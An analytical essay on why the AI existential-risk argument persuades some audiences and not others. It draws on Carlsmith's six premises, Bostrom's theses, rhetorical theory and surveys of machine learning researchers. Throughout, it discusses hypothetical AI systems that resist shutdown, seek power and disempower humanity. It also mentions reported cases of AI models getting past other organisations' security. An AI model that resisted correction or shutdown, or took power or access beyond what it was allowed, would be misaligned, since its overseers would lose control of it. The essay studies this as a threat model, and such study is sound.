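# Why AI risk arguments falter when moved between audiences with different shared premises

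## The AI risk argument and the premises it leaves unsaid

The AI risk argument is that advanced AI systems may pursue goals people did not intend and so cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Versions of it are nearly as old as the computer. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026), the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. Within a decade, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people could not stop them. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, now accept the argument, but machine learning researchers, philosophers, AI ethicists, forecasters and legislators have often rejected it.

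Both reactions appeared in one week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Former colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a top Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop, and a day later in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026) that President Trump had no concerns about extinction either.

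Public statements of the danger tend to be short. The best known, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It gives no reasons. The Center kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks. A reader who already accepts the reasons can supply them, but anyone else sees only a conclusion and a list of signatures.

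### Six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the reasons out in full in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He concentrated on what he called APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. Planning means that it makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategically aware means that this model is accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. His argument, condensed, runs as follows.

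- P1: By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
- P2: There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- P3: It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in deployment, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
- P4: Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, collectively causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
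- P5: Some of this power-seeking scales until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
- P6: That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes the ones before it. The probability of a catastrophe by this route is therefore a product:

Pr(catastrophe) = Pr(P1) × Pr(P2 | P1) × Pr(P3 | P1, P2) × … × Pr(P6 | P1 to P5)

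Carlsmith's own figures came to roughly 5 percent, which he later raised to above 10. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, doubt about any one of them lowers the result. A listener who gives all six premises 80 percent gets 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. If the same listener gives P3 only 10 percent and leaves the other five unchanged, the result drops to about 3 percent. Two people can therefore agree on five of the six premises and still disagree about whether the argument deserves a government's time.

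P3 and P4 depend on a narrow meaning of misalignment. Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned only if designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that tries to make money but loses it by misjudging a share price is incompetent, though its objectives may be fine. Misaligned behaviour looks more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation. Most misaligned behaviour would still threaten nobody's future. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of flawed objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do real harm, but the system isn't seeking power. It would be if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take the grid back. ABC News recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and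 Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI models had got past other organisations' digital security. These incidents bear on P4, but people had disabled some guardrails in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, and the harm was nowhere near Carlsmith's threshold.

P6 contains a value judgement, though it can be mistaken for a definition. Carlsmith wants to avoid disempowerment that AI systems impose after people have lost control of them, and he asks the reader to count that as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. He does not assume that humans ought always to keep power.

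Carlsmith's list leaves out some ideas that people associate with the argument. He puts less weight than earlier writers on an extremely rapid jump in AI capabilities and on one actor coming to dominate the world, and he tries to do without the idea that an AI system maximises a mathematical utility function. A critic who met an older form of the argument may therefore be rejecting a premise that the current form does not use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument somewhat differently. It maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's, but lists as a separate precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

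Carlsmith describes a broader view behind the six premises, that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force and building agents much more intelligent than people is therefore dangerous. Writers often support this view by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will shape the AI systems they build. Still, many people in AI safety find the premises plausible before examining them because they already hold some view like this.

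### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

P3 and P4 draw on two general theses about intelligence and goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote influential versions of both theses, and other philosophers have since argued against both.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the first premise orthogonality. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His example is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Greater intelligence would make it better at counting but would not in itself make it lose interest in sand, because by intelligence Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He leaves open whether a fully rational being would want something better.

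This claim about which minds are possible counters the common reassurance that a sufficiently clever machine would see what is right and do it. It does not establish P3, which also requires claims about how developers train AI systems, how often training produces the wrong objectives and how well anybody can detect the mistake. A speaker who goes straight from "an AI could have any goal" to "an AI will probably have a bad one" has skipped the premise whose absence a machine learning researcher is best placed to notice.

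Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same means are useful for achieving very different final goals. The usual examples are staying in existence, preserving one's current goals, becoming more capable, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Carlsmith illustrates the thesis with an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, and gave no direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get over the barricade, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects because doing so helped them achieve their opposing goals.

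The experiment is only modest evidence for P4, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The environment was very simple, it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and the researchers were not trying to discourage them from taking resources. Carlsmith's thesis is also more guarded than the slogan that all intelligent machines want power, and someone who hears only the slogan hears a different and much weaker argument. The thesis covers APS systems that already have problematic objectives and plan strategically in pursuit of them. He writes that we should expect such systems to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs "in general and by default".

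### What an audience has to supply

Speakers always leave things out, and Aristotle's *Rhetoric* explains that they can omit what their hearers already know. To show that a man called Dorieus has won a contest whose prize is a crown, a speaker only has to say that he won at the Olympic games. Everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown, so the hearers add that step themselves.

Aristotle called a deductive argument in public speech an enthymeme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* holds that the essential feature of an enthymeme is that it starts from something the audience already accepts, and rejects many interpreters' view that it is an argument with a premise missing. To convince a group of q, a speaker must find some p that the group already accepts, then show that q follows from p. Leaving out a step is convenient, but it is safe only where speaker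 and audience would fill the gap with the same thing. An unstated premise is a claim that an argument needs but that the speaker omits on the assumption that the audience already accepts it.

Aristotle also described two ways an argument can fail to persuade. A speaker can prove every step and lose the audience because the argument is too long, or can start from premises that people do not generally believe. The AI risk argument can fail in both ways. Its six conditional premises rest on two theses and a background view, which is a lot to explain in a committee hearing. A speaker who leaves some of this out relies on the audience to supply it, and the audience may not be able to.

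Persuasion also depends on who is speaking. Aristotle thought a speaker's apparent character mattered most where a question leaves room for doubt, and that the speaker had to seem competent, virtuous and well disposed towards the listeners. He did not expect even a master of rhetoric to persuade every audience, just as a physician cannot heal every patient, because some audiences are biased or partisan. Someone unconvinced by the AI risk argument may not hold one of its premises, or may not trust an AI company's employee to describe the dangers of AI. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball's response to the Coxon affair, expresses this distrust and treats the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself has imposed.

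### Toulmin's scheme and the off switch

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin offered a finer tool for finding an omitted step. He thought that formal logic, by dividing arguments into premises and conclusion, hid the different roles that statements play. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains his scheme with Toulmin's own example. Someone claims that a man called Harry is a British subject and offers a fact, or datum, that he was born in Bermuda. If a listener asks how the claim follows from the datum, the answer is the warrant, a general rule that licenses the step. A listener who doubts the rule can ask for its backing, in this case British nationality law. The qualifier marks how strong the conclusion is, and the rebuttal lists the exceptions.

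The scheme fits a step that people in AI safety often take in one breath: "it has a goal, so it will resist shutdown."

| Element | Harry | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Datum | He was born in Bermuda | It has a goal that reaches into the future |
| Claim | He is a British subject | It will resist shutdown |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | An agent with such a goal will generally try to stay in operation, because it can then do more to achieve the goal |
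| Qualifier | Presumably | By default |
| Backing | Statutes on nationality | Bostrom's reasoning about means and ends |
| Rebuttal | Unless his parents were aliens, or he has become an American | Unless developers have counteracted the tendency, or the goal does not depend on this particular system surviving |

The speaker states only the datum and the claim. Someone who has read Bostrom can easily supply the warrant. Someone who hasn't may think the speaker is confusing machines with animals and crediting software with a fear of death. Bostrom argues that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, even an agent that neither fears death nor values its own survival would have a reason to survive, because surviving would help it achieve its goals.

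A sceptic can object to any row, and each objection calls for a different reply. One may deny the datum, arguing that a language model answering questions has no lasting goal. Another may accept both datum and warrant but rely on the exceptions. Stephen Omohundro, whose work on "AI drives" preceded Bostrom's paper, described them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A listener who assumes that engineers will counteract them can accept Omohundro's account without being alarmed. That listener disputes P3, so explaining instrumental convergence further will not answer the objection. Bostrom himself gives another exception, which is that software able to copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, so long as something goes on pursuing the goal.

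The backing row varies most from audience to audience. Toulmin observed that different fields back their warrants in different ways. A system of classification backs the warrant that a whale will be a mammal, law backs the warrant that a Bermudan will be a Briton, and statistics back the warrant that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. Bostrom backs the shutdown warrant with a chain of reasoning, as is normal in philosophy. An engineer may want measurements of real systems, and the hide-and-seek result helps only a little because it concerns control of resources, not survival. Stating the reasoning more carefully would not change that engineer's mind.

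### Inferential distance

People in AI safety usually call this problem inferential distance, meaning the number of steps between what an audience already accepts and the claim a speaker puts to it. The term comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, an October 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest advocates of the AI risk argument. Yudkowsky imagines a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. A physicist who grew up with the history of science from Newton to Einstein finds this compelling. Someone without that background finds it interesting but not decisive, and concludes that the biologist is infatuated with a pet idea, while the biologist decides the listener is an idiot. Yudkowsky complains that explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or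 more.

Yudkowsky traced the habit to human evolution. In a band of at most 200 hunter-gatherers, everyone shared nearly all background knowledge, so a person who said something with no obvious support was a liar or a fool. The post gives no evidence for this history, but its practical advice doesn't depend on it. That advice is to start from what the audience knows or accepts, and never to rely on a consideration more heavily than the audience yet has reason to. This is close to Aristotle's advice, but Yudkowsky adds that an audience that has missed a premise seldom notices the gap and instead finds the speaker crazy or condescending.

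### Premises that the field itself has not written down

People in AI safety do not all hold the same premises, McLean (2024) found in *Big Picture AI Safety*, so the unstated premises cannot simply be written out and handed over. Euan McLean of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made. He asked them to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others. He conducted the interviews partly because many ideas and opinions, he wrote, are "not written down anywhere" and exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

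That was McLean's impression going in, and he did not measure it. Carlsmith's premises were already public, but the interviews suggest that people who shared a conclusion differed a good deal in their private assumptions. Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. (McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other eight did not necessarily doubt it.) Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up version of the language models of the day, while four expected something quite different. McLean often had to push people to describe a concrete catastrophe, and some described outcomes other than the takeover story. Daniel Filan imagined humans confined to something like a wildlife preserve while AI systems ran the economy. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems nobody could trust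 to follow social and legal rules would bring down the institutions that depend on trust. Nora Belrose gave takeover about a 1 percent chance and a lasting, extreme concentration of wealth and power about 5 percent.

Two objections from inside the field challenge the premises. Alex Turner pointed out that language models usually grasp what a person wants from a few words, unlike the literal-minded genie of older stories, which misreads every wish. If that holds for far more capable systems, P3 is doubtful. Jamie Bernardi accepted the danger but gave a different reason for it: an AI that becomes power-seeking may have learned this from human data rather than through instrumental convergence. In Toulmin's terms, this is a new warrant for an old claim. An outsider who had rejected the old warrant would have no way of knowing that some insiders had moved on from it too. Both remarks date from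 the GPT-4 era, and the systems have changed a great deal since.

Holly Elmore told McLean that if she did not know why it was impossible for AI to cause problems, she would assume that it could, and that this was unacceptable. Her argument relies on another premise missing from P1 to P6, about the burden of proof, meaning which side must supply evidence and how much. She expects developers to show that their systems are safe, while many people expect whoever predicts a disaster to show that it will happen. Two listeners could assign the same probabilities to all six premises and still disagree about what to do, perhaps without noticing that they differ on the burden of proof.

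The respondents also had views on why the argument falters with new audiences. Nine worried that the field leaned too heavily on abstract theory, in particular Yudkowsky's early essays and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Eight found it too insular. David Krueger thought that outsiders fill every gap in their knowledge with "wildly optimistic assumptions". On his account, they supply the missing premise themselves, as Aristotle's hearer does, but it differs from the one the speaker had in mind. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people in the field were deferring to others without realising it. If he is right, some people who accept the argument hold its conclusion without its premises, and could not pass those premises on.

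Seventeen conversations cannot establish how common any of this is. McLean chose people for variety, seniority and availability, and all of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the counts probably understate support for the classic takeover story.

### Unsound, or sound and not accepted

Yudkowsky's biologist is right about evolution, so the reader knows from the start that the baffled listener is the one missing something. But a speaker who was just as many steps from the audience, and had gone wrong at the fourth, would get the same blank looks and feel just as misunderstood. Inferential distance can therefore explain why a true claim fails to persuade, but it cannot show that the claim is true.

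An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. P1 to P6 form a valid argument almost by construction, since anyone who grants all six has already granted the catastrophe. Whether the argument is sound depends on how AI systems, and the people who build them, behave over the coming decades, which nobody can yet check. Whether an audience accepts it depends instead on what that audience believes at the time. An audience can reject a sound argument because it doesn't hold P3, or reject an unsound one because it knows something about P3 that the speaker doesn't. People who share a false premise can also accept a bad argument, and this is as possible among AI safety researchers as at the Pentagon.

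A reaction alone therefore tells us little about whether people lack a premise or disagree with it. We can learn more by stating the missing premise and giving the reasons for it. If people then change their minds, they probably lacked the premise. If they understand it and still don't accept it, and give reasons, then it is a crux, a question whose answer would change their minds about the conclusion, and they may be right about it. Until someone has tried this with a given audience, both explanations remain possible, and they can remain possible even after a well-argued refusal.

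## Machine learning researchers: what interviews, a reading test and a survey found

Vael Gates came close to trying this with machine learning researchers, who design and train the systems the argument is about. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 of them individually, presenting parts of the AI risk argument and discussing their objections. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's largest conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. Gates and a colleague later tagged the transcripts to count the most common answers. The interviews took place about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the numbers may not reflect researchers' views since then.

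### Two claims and the replies to them

Gates asked about two claims in particular. The alignment claim was that highly intelligent AI systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous. The instrumental convergence claim was that such systems "will have an incentive" to stop people from switching them off or getting in the way of their goals, and that this is dangerous too. The researchers split fairly evenly on both.

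Researchers who rejected the alignment claim mostly gave engineering reasons. Some said that people would test AI systems and add safeguards before releasing them, and some said that designers would choose an objective that did not cause the problem. Others expected the normal course of AI development to solve it, though Gates's team warned that this category covered a very mixed set of answers. Researchers who rejected the shutdown claim most often said that designers would write the loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise) to keep any such incentive from causing trouble, or that humans or other AI systems would provide oversight.

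Few of these replies dispute that a goal can give a system a reason to avoid being switched off. In Toulmin's terms, they rely on the rebuttal, the clause that begins "unless developers have counteracted the tendency", rather than disputing the warrant. The objections apply to different premises among Carlsmith's six.

| Objection in the interviews | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| AGI will never come, or will not come for a century or more | P1: APS systems become feasible by 2070 |
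| Designers will choose the right objective | P3: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive |
| Normal development will solve alignment | P3 |
| Testing will catch the fault before release | P4: some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways |
| Humans or other AI systems will oversee the system | P4, or P5 if the overseers step in late |
| Humans are misaligned with one another too, so the damage has a ceiling | P5: power-seeking scales until it disempowers humanity |
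| Alignment need not be perfect | None of the six |
| Misuse, or some other global danger, is worse | None of the six |

The reply that alignment need not be perfect is a good answer to the sentence Gates read out, but not to Carlsmith's argument. Gates's wording suggests that any departure from exactly what designers intended is dangerous, whereas P3 concerns only systems that seek power, and Carlsmith's faulty electrical grid did not seek it. A researcher could have rejected Gates's sentence as too strong and still accepted P3, and the count of who agreed does not distinguish that researcher from one who rejects both.

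Seventeen people raised the objection about misuse, and 11 raised the one about larger dangers. Both objections are about priorities. Someone can assign modest probabilities to all six premises and still think other problems deserve the money first.

P1 was an obstacle in 2022. Three-quarters of the participants said that humanity would eventually build AGI, which the interviews defined only loosely. Of these, 32 percent expected it within 50 years, 40 percent in 50 to 200 years and 18 percent later than that, while 28 percent gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer. Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 was then 48 years away, so only about a quarter of all participants clearly held P1 as he wrote it. Many of the rest accepted the premise without its date, which makes the argument much less urgent.

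Another 22 percent thought AGI would never come. Their most common reason was that they couldn't see it arising from the progress around them. Some people did not hold this view firmly. Thirty said at some point that AGI would not happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might, and two of those nine put it within 50 years. Gates's team checked four of the nine transcripts and found that the estimate came after the denial, which suggests that those four people revised their view as they talked.

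People who accepted either of Gates's claims were quite likely to expect AGI, but many who expected AGI still thought the claims were wrong. For this audience, accepting P1 seems to have been almost a precondition for debating P3 and P4.

Five or six months later, Gates's team contacted the participants again, and 95 percent responded. Fifty-one percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. This suggests that not everyone in the sample had already considered and rejected the argument. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety before the interview, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

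The 51 percent figure is limited evidence that the interviews persuaded people. Participants judged for themselves whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and such an effect need not be a move towards the argument. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who had spent the time discussing something else. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their mind about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

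Gates also asked 55 of the participants whether they would consider working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. One reason the others gave was that they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems.

### Eight introductions for one audience

If conversations could change researchers' minds, texts might change more of them. Gates and Collin Burns explored this in a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They randomly selected researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021, and about 28 of them read eight short introductions to AI safety. The readers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

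Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* ranked highest on all three scales, followed by Gates's talk about the interviews and Sam Bowman's essay for researchers who work on language. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning ranked near the bottom, and Carlsmith's recorded talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI, the subject of his six premises, ranked last. Gates and Burns thought these last two were excellent, and reported that people in effective altruism, the movement from which much of the AI safety field grew, tended to agree.

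Carlsmith states his premises explicitly, yet these readers liked his piece least. That counts against the idea that the argument fails with outsiders only because its speakers leave things out. The readers' written comments suggest some reasons. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears or existential risk, and they wanted empirical evidence and realistic rather than speculative material. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers, which is a complaint about the speaker. Because Gates and Burns left the authors' names on the readings, it is unclear how much of Steinhardt's success was due to what he wrote and how much to his being a machine learning researcher.

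Steinhardt's series still includes some philosophy. He distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems that existing systems already have, from a philosophical approach, which reasons about the limit of very advanced systems and tolerates thought experiments that look implausible today. Before presenting any thought experiments, he explains to engineers why they might need some of the philosophical approach, which gives readers who distrust such experiments a reason to put up with them.

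The rankings are not very reliable. Everyone went through the materials in the same order, with Russell and Bowman at the start and Carlsmith straight after Steinhardt, and a first encounter with an unfamiliar idea may affect how people respond to whatever follows. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4. A commenter calculated that if readers in general liked the two equally, a gap that wide would turn up about 29 percent of the time. The difference between the top and the bottom of the list is probably more reliable than the order within either end.

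A more serious limitation is that the readers never said whether a text had changed their estimate of the danger. Another commenter noted that the two unpopular pieces were perhaps the most direct about extinction, and that gentler introductions might win people over to work that has little to do with it. Readers can find a text easy to agree with because it makes modest claims. A third commenter thought the exercise assumed that the arguments were right and only the framing was at fault, when knowledgeable people might have reasons for not believing them. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more technical primers and more published papers to send to researchers. Some safety researchers were already writing for the conferences.

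### What researchers knew and what they feared

Field (2025) built the questionnaire for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* from Gates's interviews. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts, then rewrote the top nine as statements that people could accept or reject on a five-point scale. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors. About a tenth took part, and the final sample was 111. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field had attended.

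This group was still divided over P1. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, although Field had defined it demandingly, as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27 percent thought existing machine learning methods could produce it. Thirty-seven percent expected future AI systems to be tools without goals or drives of their own, which implies that no one will build the planning, strategically aware systems described in P2. Thirty-five percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, which contradicts P5. But 51 percent expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, which is a large part of what P4 requires.

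In the survey, 77 percent of respondents (78 in Field's abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This cannot mean that 77 percent accept the AI risk argument. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. A careful engineer could agree that researchers should be concerned while thinking that each of P3 to P5 is improbable.

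Field found that people who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that the off switch would work, and to want AGI sooner. People who expected self-preservation to emerge tended to think researchers should worry. Field calls these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Because the outlooks are patterns of correlation among beliefs, some of them moderate, the 111 respondents don't divide into two camps, and many presumably hold a mixture.

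The tool view disputes the datum in Toulmin's scheme, which here is the statement that the system has a goal. One respondent wrote that intelligence and autonomy are orthogonal, and that large language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". The respondent used Bostrom's word "orthogonal" for nearly the opposite purpose, to say that an intelligent system could have no goal at all. Explaining instrumental convergence to this person would be pointless, because the thesis is about systems that have goals.

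Few respondents knew the thesis by name. Twenty-one percent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, which overstates their unfamiliarity. For scalable oversight, methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 23 and 58 percent.

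People who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought we could always just turn an AI system off, compared with 41 percent of those who weren't. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

That may be so, but the survey results have other possible explanations. People who are already worried may read more about the subject, so concern could produce familiarity. The sample also includes safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are professionally concerned with the risks. Even ten or so of them could create a correlation across all 111 respondents that is weak or absent among the rest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated is also modest, at −0.23, and accounts for about 5 percent of the variation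 in that belief. Knowing a term is also different from holding the premise it names. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so many must have believed something like instrumental convergence without recognising the phrase.

One part of the study could have separated cause from effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked for their views on the nine statements before and after reading it. The texts were a piece by Stuart Russell that Gates and Burns had also used, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a *WIRED* article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario drew much the same response as the *WIRED* article.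 Respondents rated Russell's text the most convincing.

Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. A five-minute extract also can't teach people much. The result may differ from Gates's 51 percent because, in a long conversation, an interviewer can find out what a particular person doubts. The contrast may equally reflect the difference between asking people whether their views have changed and measuring whether they have. Finding out whether missing knowledge explains the wider disagreement would require studying other audiences too.

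One of Field's readers complained that the text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from past data points and said that anyone who could forecast like that would be rich.

### Careless about risk, or wary of theory

Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the trouble came more from mental habits than from any premise. He started from a mid-2022 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, in which 48 percent put the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more. Yet the field carried on much as before. Bensinger concluded that most machine learning researchers had no worked-out case against the argument. In his view, they had not thought about it much, were somewhat worried, and assumed that things would go well unless overwhelming evidence turned up.

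Bensinger blamed this partly on a confusion between cautious predictions and cautious decisions, which he illustrated with a toll bridge from one of Yudkowsky's early papers. A cautious forecaster of the bridge's revenue would assume half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designing it would assume ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy lorries. A researcher who predicts that AI will have modest effects sounds sober but, in his view, is using a forecaster's kind of caution when the job calls for an engineer's.

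Bensinger also thought that researchers were waiting for an unmistakable warning that would never come, because every early sign would be open to dispute. He accused them of treating AGI as one more machine learning system, and so taking the harmlessness of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as evidence that AGI would be safe. And he suspected that people think about extinction in the detached way they think about films and myths. Bensinger considers disaster very likely, and he is explaining why people fail to act on a danger he assumes is real.

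A commenter on his essay made roughly this complaint, writing that Bensinger described machine learning researchers as if they shared his picture of the world and made bad decisions within it. The commenter thought the real disagreement was over how much to trust an abstract argument for a strong conclusion without data that bear directly on it. In the commenter's view, Bensinger trusts such arguments a good deal, the philosopher David Thorstad trusts them less, and a laboratory scientist with little patience for philosophy trusts them less still. On this account, the researchers surveyed give a number when asked but don't seriously consider extinction as an outcome, so they aren't failing to act on something they believe.

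The surveys offer some support for the commenter. In 2022 AI Impacts, a research organisation that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, asked about extinction in more than one way. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median probability of 10 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment because humans cannot control AI, but only 5 percent for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, even though the second category includes the first. AI Impacts randomly gives different wordings to different people, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But if researchers had settled opinions, the median would hardly halve when the question became broader.

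In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, those who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everybody else. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites this in response to critics who suspected that people already worried about AI were more likely to respond, and so pushed the figures up. It is a good reply to the charge of bias, but the same result would appear if many respondents used 5 percent as a round number for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

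The complaints in the reading test also support this explanation, since people who merely failed to act on their beliefs would have had no particular reason to dislike philosophy. If the commenter is right, these researchers lack the general warrant that careful reasoning about systems nobody has built can tell us something reliable about them. That warrant is hard to supply because the obvious defence of abstract reasoning is more abstract reasoning. Bensinger could fairly answer that distrust of theory is no reason for confidence either, since finding the argument for AI risk unconvincing does not show that AI will be safe.

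### What has moved since 2022

P1 has moved most. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the median was 2047. The 13-year shift is approximate, because AI Impacts had widened its pool from two publication venues to six and the dates depend heavily on the question's wording. The median probability of extinction or a similar outcome shows no comparable jump. AI Impacts reports that it has been at least 5 percent in every survey since 2016. People can expect AGI sooner without expecting it to go worse, and these results give little support to those who thought shorter timelines would settle the argument.

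Another survey seems at first to contradict these figures. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only about 3 percent gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk, while 11 percent mentioned malicious use, 9 percent misinformation, and 4 percent alignment and control. Eighty-seven percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The paper came out in March 2026, but the team collected the answers in June and July 2024, so they do not describe opinion in 2026.

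The two results are compatible, since a researcher can think that extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The teams disagree about which question to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its existential-risk framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts concedes that a few people decline for such reasons, but thinks they are too few to matter much.

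The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15 percent, compared with about 4 percent for the survey by O'Donovan's team, which invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses. The team reports a rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

The survey also supports the pattern in Gates's interviews. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2 percent named hype. Among those who did not, 1 percent named existential risk or alignment and 10 percent named hype. Concern about losing control of AGI was more common among those who thought it inevitable, but even they rarely named it as their main worry.

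The evidence from 2026 is more dramatic but harder to compare. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. One signatory was John Schulman, whose essay on common arguments about alignment was one of the eight texts in the reading test. Because signatories choose themselves, their number does not show what share of the profession agrees. Still, the researchers in 2022 had asked to hear from AI researchers, and the statement carries the views of more than a thousand people at leading AI companies.

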